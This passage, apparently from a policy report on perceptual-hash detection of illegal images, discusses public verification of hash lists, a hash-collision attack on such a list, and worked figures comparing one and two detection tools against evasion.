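These designs all protect the list or the user's privacy, but none prevents evasion when it uses a perceptual hash, because the phone's owner can study the hash function, as happened with NeuralHash.

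### Public verification

Outsiders cannot check the contents of a list they cannot read. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three remedies. Child-protection groups could certify that they had approved the list, the service could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it, and users would eventually learn of false matches involving their pictures. These proofs, which so far exist only as research designs, could also partly answer the complaint in South Korea that outsiders cannot verify the state database.

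In their talk *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, Teague and Cohney (2024) described a possible attack. An attacker makes a terrorist image with the same hash as "Tank Man", the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, and makes sure the authorities find the image. Once they add it to their list, the system flags everyone who shares "Tank Man".

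Teague and Cohney point out that proving an image is not on the list helps only people who know which image to ask about, and that it is hard to prove that no similar hash is listed either. Somebody might think to ask about "Tank Man", but if the police added a whistleblower's unpublished photographs, outsiders would not know to ask about them. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether a list deserves trust.

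### What a second tool adds

Operators could also run two different tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that one tool misses 5% of ordinary copies and 90% of images that someone has altered to evade it, and that these altered images make up 10% of illegal uploads. The tool catches

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%

of illegal uploads overall, but only 10% of the evading images.

The operator now adds a second tool and flags anything that either one matches. Assume that the tools miss ordinary copies independently, so that both miss only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of them. Assume also that 20% of the images that evade the first tool evade the second for the same reason, and that the second tool treats the rest as ordinary copies and misses 5%. Together the tools miss

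0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 21.6%

of the evading images. If each tool wrongly matches one innocent image in a million, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Ordinary copies caught | Evading images caught | All illegal uploads caught | Wrong flags per billion innocent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 1,000 |
| Two tools, 20% of evasions transfer | 99.75% | 78% | 97.6% | About 2,000 |
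| Two tools, all evasions transfer | 99.75% | 10% | 90.8% | About 2,000 |

If all evasions transfer, the second tool still raises the overall detection rate by more than four percentage points, but only because it catches more ordinary copies. An operator that looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that its detection had become harder to evade.

The assumption about ordinary copies is optimistic, since a badly degraded picture is probably hard for both tools. If they missed exactly the same ordinary copies, the pair would catch 93.3% overall with 20% transfer, and would do no better than one tool with full transfer. The calculation also assumes that the attacker works only against the first tool. An attacker who has both can keep altering an image until it evades both, which moves the result closer to the table's last row. The second tool is therefore much more useful if it stays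 on a server.

The extra 1,000 wrong flags should be manageable for a company that handles a billion images, and there may be fewer. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation methods for encrypted services, puts the lowest known false match rate for a perceptual hash at three in 100 million. At that rate, a second tool would raise the number of wrong flags from 30 to 60. The company could avoid nearly all wrong flags by requiring both tools to match, but under the same assumptions it would catch only about 82% of illegal uploads, fewer than with one tool.

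### One tool or several

Sharing a single tool has practical advantages. A volunteer who runs a forum may struggle to install even one, and can't pay people to review flags from two. A single tool is also easier to audit. Microsoft needed 16 attempts to get one system through South Korea's test, and a supplier with six families of detectors might have to put six systems through a similar test. If someone finds a flaw, the supplier has one program to fix, and a hosted service can deliver the fix to every customer at once.

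The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that diversity is unnecessary. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) said its authors knew of no real attacks on perceptual hashes in more than a decade of use, but successful evasions go unreported, and the fast attacks on PhotoDNA came four years later.

The best compromise is probably to run several different detectors behind one hosted service. A small operator would still send one request and get one answer, and the supplier could replace one detector while the others kept working. Image Intercept already combines PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes and a method from the Icelandic company Videntifier. The cryptographic hashes don't help against evasion, but the Videntifier method could provide a second check if it covers the same images. The EU Centre could host a similar combination, although Article 50 is mainly about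 tools that operators install themselves.

Such a service would receive every customer's images or hashes, and an outage or a wrong entry would affect every customer. It also could not check end-to-end encrypted messages unless users' phones sent it the images or their hashes.
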